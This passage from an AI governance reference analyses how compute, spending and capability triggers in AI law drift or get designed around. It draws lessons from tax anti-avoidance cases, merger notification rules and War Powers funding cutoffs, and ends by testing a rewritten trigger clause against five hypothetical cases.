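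A trigger based on a company's spending can miss a small company with a dangerous model. The cost of reaching a given ability keeps falling. *The governance misspecification problem* gives the example of a basic image classifier that cost $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021, which means the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 each year. A firm that distills someone else's model may never spend enough to qualify. The trigger would also impose duties on a rich company whose AI research is only for recommending films.

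Companies would also argue about what counts as AI research, since they would want to classify as much of their spending as possible as something else. Accountants have long experience of the opposite problem, because tax credits reward companies for classifying spending as research. Revenue is easier to check but is a worse proxy, because a company that releases nothing may earn nothing. Spending seems better for finding the companies that need permanent supervision, with a separate condition for capable models made elsewhere.

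### Letting officials change the trigger

If drift is unavoidable, the law must give someone the power to respond to it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats an updating mechanism as necessary for any compute threshold. One such mechanism is the European Commission's power to designate models trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations.

A regulator with the power to revise a trigger may not use it. Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, examined eight EU digital laws from 2022 to 2024 and found that only the Commission can start a revision under any of them. Six of the laws contain phrases such as "where appropriate" that make reviews close to optional. The AI Act lists technological breakthroughs among the reasons for revising it, but provides only that the Commission "may" propose changes. Schrepel would let national authorities,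 technical bodies and civil society groups force a review once a measured threshold is crossed. This seems sensible for reviews, but letting all of them rewrite the trigger would be chaotic.

A legislature could also write the change in advance. Skladany, in *Adaptive AI Laws*, proposes laws with sliding scales that tighten automatically as models become more powerful. A compute threshold could follow algorithmic progress by a formula:

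threshold = 10^26 × 2^(−months ÷ 9)

A law could make its compute threshold halve automatically every nine months, to keep pace with gains in training efficiency. A threshold that started at 10^26 operations would fall to 6.25 × 10^24, a sixteenth of its original level, after three years. Officials wouldn't have to act for this to happen, and lobbyists couldn't delay it. But the nine months is an estimate of how long efficiency takes to double. If efficiency actually tripled every year, the threshold should have fallen 27-fold in that time, and the law would again miss models it was meant to cover.

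The power to update a rule can also be used to weaken it. Officials repeatedly raised the supercomputer limit during the 1990s, and New York City's enforcement agency used its rule-making power to narrow the city's law on hiring software. One safeguard is to make loosening harder than tightening. The AI Act lets the Commission add high-risk uses to its list. Article 7(3) also lets it remove them, contrary to what Schrepel writes, but only if the use no longer poses a significant risk and the removal does not reduce the overall level of protection. This is a decent model for a compute threshold, though it could keep an outdated burden in place for years.

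In the United States, the courts are a further obstacle. Until 2024, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. An agency that stretched "training run" to include synthetic data could no longer expect judges to defer. The Court left room for statutes that expressly give an agency the power to define a term. In those cases, judges mainly check that the agency stayed within its limits and gave good reasons. Congress should therefore expressly authorize the regulator to define "training compute" and change the threshold.

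Speed is a separate problem. Federal agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, take comments and then wait 30 days before the final version takes effect. They can skip some of this for "good cause", or issue a rule first and take comments later, but both shortcuts invite lawsuits. Gregory Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future*, an article against technology-specific statutes, adds that rulemaking has become so slow and risky that many agencies avoid it and rely on informal guidance.

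*How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) proposes that an AI law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Such a sunset clause forces someone to ask whether the law works, but the safeguards also lapse if the legislature is deadlocked. An expiry date is safer on a permission than on a safeguard. Under the U.S. Senate bill on war powers, for example, any authorization to use force would expire within two years, so the president would have to ask for a new one.

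### What tax law does about avoidance

Tax authorities have dealt for a century with people who arrange their affairs to fall just outside a rule. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), Evelyn Gregory wanted to take some shares out of a company she owned without paying tax on a dividend. Within six days, she created a new corporation, moved the shares into it, and dissolved it. Every step met the statute's definition of a tax-free reorganization. The Supreme Court upheld the tax anyway, because the new corporation had no business purpose and the operation was not what Congress had meant.

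Congress put a version of this approach into the tax code in 2010. A transaction has to meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, and the taxpayer has to have a substantial purpose for it, both apart from saving federal income tax. Canada's general anti-avoidance rule is broader. Roughly, it lets tax officials cancel a tax benefit if avoiding tax was one of the main purposes of a transaction and the result defeats the purpose of the provisions involved.

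A 2023 Canadian tax case closely resembles the problem of legal triggers. The company Deans Knight had about C$90 million in unused losses and other deductions. Canadian law restricts their use once somebody acquires control of the company, and courts had long read "control" as owning enough votes to elect the board. An investor used a contract to get most of what a controlling shareholder would have had without buying that many votes, so the trigger was not met. Canada's Supreme Court still denied the deductions, 7 to 1, because the arrangement achieved exactly what the restriction was meant to prevent.

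The deal dated from 2008, so the rule took 15 years to work. The rule also creates uncertainty for honest taxpayers. Britain limits its own rule to arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as reasonable, and requires officials to consult an independent panel before using it. Many tax systems also give binding answers in advance on request.

An AI law could borrow all of this by requiring the regulator to ignore any step that a developer took mainly to stay outside the trigger, offering advance rulings, and limiting the penalty to money, since vague criminal laws are vulnerable in court. These anti-avoidance rules would deal with design-around, such as a company that stops training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations and has a subsidiary finish the job. They would do little about drift such as distillation, because developers distill models to save money, and a court would find that a legitimate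 business purpose.

Numerical triggers work best with a rule on what counts toward the total. American merger law, in force since the 1970s, requires companies to notify the government of deals above a certain value. Shares the buyer already owns count toward that value, regulators disregard any arrangement made to avoid notification, and the threshold rises each year with the size of the economy. This is about the best-protected numerical trigger in American law, but companies still test its limits. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, and paid it about $650 million, largely to license its models. The companies did not report this as a merger, and antitrust officials began looking into whether they should have.

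A rule that combined the compute of unrelated companies would make a university responsible for an enormous model it had downloaded and slightly adjusted. Limiting the rule to affiliates and to companies working under a common plan avoids that, but then the regulator has to prove that the plan exists.

### Deadlines and money

A trigger does little if the regulated party can ignore its consequences. Reformers of the War Powers Resolution have therefore focused on consequences that take effect without another vote.

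The U.S. Senate bill requires authorization before the fighting starts, except to repel an attack or an immediate threat. In those emergencies the president gets 20 days instead of 60, plus up to 10 more for a safe withdrawal. The count begins with the operation rather than with a report. Murphy said at the launch that this would "flip the script" on how hostilities begin and end (Rev, 2021). If the emergency rule had applied to the Iran war, the limit would have run out on March 20, 2026, or on March 30 with the full extension. The ceasefire that President Trump used to stop the 60-day count came later, on April 7.

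A short deadline leaves less time for a convenient truce, but it doesn't rule one out. The bill lets a president skip the request for authorization if he certifies that he has stopped and "does not intend to reintroduce" the forces. He could later change his mind, and the bill sets no minimum pause in the fighting before a new countdown can begin.

After the deadline, the bill would bar anyone from spending federal funds on the operation, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". The *National Security Reforms and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* from Representative McGovern's office describes a House counterpart with the same kind of automatic cut-off, reintroduced in the 2023–2024 Congress. Ruhl also wants to amend the Resolution to strengthen it, and Finucane and Bridgeman (2026), in *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One*, call for a standing ban on funding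 unauthorized hostilities.

Cutting off funds works better than a bare order to withdraw because it involves more people. A separate law makes it a crime for officials to knowingly spend money that Congress has not provided. Prosecutions are practically unknown, but the law gives budget officers a personal reason to ask questions, which generals lack. A budget officer would ask the administration's own lawyers, though, and if they said that there were no hostilities, the payments would continue. In 2026, a draft bill in the U.S. House of Representatives proposed adding a funding bar to the existing Resolution, using its old phrases "hostilities" and "imminent involvement in hostilities". PolicySoup's *H.R. 9964 (119th)* (2026) shows that a bill with the same title went to committee on July 27. Because "hostilities" is undefined, the funding bar would be open to the same disputes about what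 the word means.

The military might also find other ways to pay for an operation after Congress cuts its funds. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Limit Military Operations* discusses, for example, a law from 1861 that lets the military buy necessities such as food and fuel on credit.

Congress can also cut off funds for one war at a time, but each cutoff takes a new law, which a president can veto. Congress tried to end the bombing of Cambodia this way, according to The Cipher Brief, but President Nixon's veto threat led to a compromise that extended the funding. A federal appeals court then relied on that compromise when it let the bombing continue. The latest attempt is an amendment to the spending bill that the government needs by December 11, described in *Duckworth, Kaine, Merkley Announce New Amendment to Cut Off Funding* (2026), from Senator Merkley's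 office. A standing rule would avoid the need for a new vote each time, but Congress would have to enact it first, and Just Security expects that to require overriding a veto.

AI law has an easier equivalent, which is to bar a developer from releasing or using a covered model until it has filed the required tests. But a severe consequence can make people reluctant to admit that the condition has been met, just as presidents are reluctant to call military action "hostilities". A broad trigger should therefore lead to something mild, such as a notice, and only a narrower trigger should stop the work.

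### Leaving it to general law

Some scholars would rely on existing law instead of writing a trigger. Gregory Dickinson argues that the laws on fraud, negligence and product liability already cover most of what people fear from AI, and have survived every change in technology so far. He and Frazier compare technology-specific statutes for AI to "pouring wet cement during an earthquake". Dickinson thinks new statutes mostly reflect panic and end up protecting large companies that can afford to comply. His example is a Mississippi age-verification law that led Bluesky, a small social network, to stop operating in the state.

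General law has an advantage because a company can't avoid being found careless by staying under a compute threshold. Lawsuits also bring out facts that no legislature could have known in advance.

But liability mostly comes after the harm. A company that caused the kind of catastrophe California's law is meant to prevent might not be able to pay for the damage. A victim also has to know that a model was involved, which is unlikely if the developer never released it. Dickinson and Frazier accept narrow, temporary statutes for truly new risks that affect whole systems, so their position is closer to that of the supporters of triggers than their rhetoric suggests. General law is a good backstop for cases a trigger misses, but it does little to reveal dangers early.

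### A rewritten trigger, and five cases

The clause below is this reference's own illustration, and no legislature has considered it. It starts from a compute-only trigger: *a developer must notify the regulator and test a model before release if it used more than 10^26 operations to train it.*

The new version applies before a company releases a model to anyone, and also before its own staff rely on the model for work other than testing it. The company must notify the regulator and test the model if any one of these conditions is true:

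- **Compute.** The training behind the model's parameters took more than 10^26 operations in total, whoever performed them, including the generation of private training data.
- **Ancestry.** The company deliberately trained the model on the outputs of a model that itself meets one of these conditions, and used more than 10^25 operations to do so.
- **Ability.** The model took more than 10^24 operations and reaches a set score on the regulator's tests for dangerous abilities, which the company must run with 100 times the usual inference compute.
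- **Company.** The company and its affiliates spent more than $1 billion on AI research in the past year, and the model took more than 10^25 operations.

The regulator may ignore steps taken mainly to avoid these conditions. It may lower any of the numbers by rule, but may raise one only after showing that the change would not reduce protection. It has 30 days to excuse a model from further duties.

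| Case | Compute-only trigger | Rewritten trigger |
|---|---|---|
| A model distilled with 3 × 10^25 operations from a rival's 2 × 10^26 model | Misses it | Catches it by ancestry |
| A 4 × 10^26 model that only the developer's engineers use | Misses it, since there is no release | Catches it at the first working use |
| A 5 × 10^24 model run with 100 times the usual inference | Misses it | Catches it if the tests reveal the ability |
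| A 2 × 10^26 model that only forecasts the weather | Catches it needlessly | Catches it needlessly, for up to 30 days |
| A release trained by two companies with 6 × 10^25 operations each | Probably misses it | Catches it, since the total is 1.2 × 10^26 |

The new version does better on four of the five, but not reliably.

Applying a trigger based on ancestry requires information about the teacher model. Most companies do not disclose their training compute, so the distiller may honestly not know whether its teacher meets a condition. The trigger also needs the word "deliberately", because text written by AI models is all over the internet and almost every new model would otherwise have a covered ancestor. But the word allows a developer to collect the same text from public websites and claim that it was included by accident.

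The unreleased model is formally covered from the day engineers start relying on it. But they can call much of their ordinary work "testing", particularly at a company whose product is AI. With the company condition, the regulator at least knows which companies to inspect, and resident outside evaluators could check what the staff are doing.

The small model is the hardest case. By Toby Ord's rule of thumb, using 100 times the inference compute matches the effect of 1.4 orders of magnitude more training compute, so this model could perform like one trained with about 1.3 × 10^26 operations. Only the ability condition can cover it, and only at the inference level the regulator chose. If a customer later runs the model with 10,000 times the usual compute, or connects it to a tool nobody had thought of, the tests will not have covered that use. A model that anyone can download is even harder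 to cover, because the developer cannot see how people use it.

The weather model poses a problem when the regulator is too busy to answer. If models are excused automatically after 30 days without a reply, an understaffed office will excuse dangerous models along with harmless ones. If the duties continue until the regulator replies, forecasters will wait for months. Automatic excusal suits a weather model, while a model that can write malware should stay under the duties, but the regulator may not know at first which kind it has.

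The split training run is easier to cover, because the clause counts operations, not companies. A developer could still train ten specialized models with 9 × 10^24 operations each and combine them behind one piece of software. None of the models would meet the first, second or fourth condition, and each might pass the ability tests when tested alone. Testing the whole product would solve that, but the trigger would then need a definition of "product".

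The new version also covers many more models. Based on Kumar and Manning's projections, there will be very roughly 60 to 160 models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. The ancestry and company conditions could bring in most of them, and every developer of a model above 10^24 operations would have to run the ability tests to find out whether the law applied. That would be a real expense for a company with ten employees. Setting the floor for testing at 10^25 would spare such a company the expense, but it would also exempt the small model with heavy inference.
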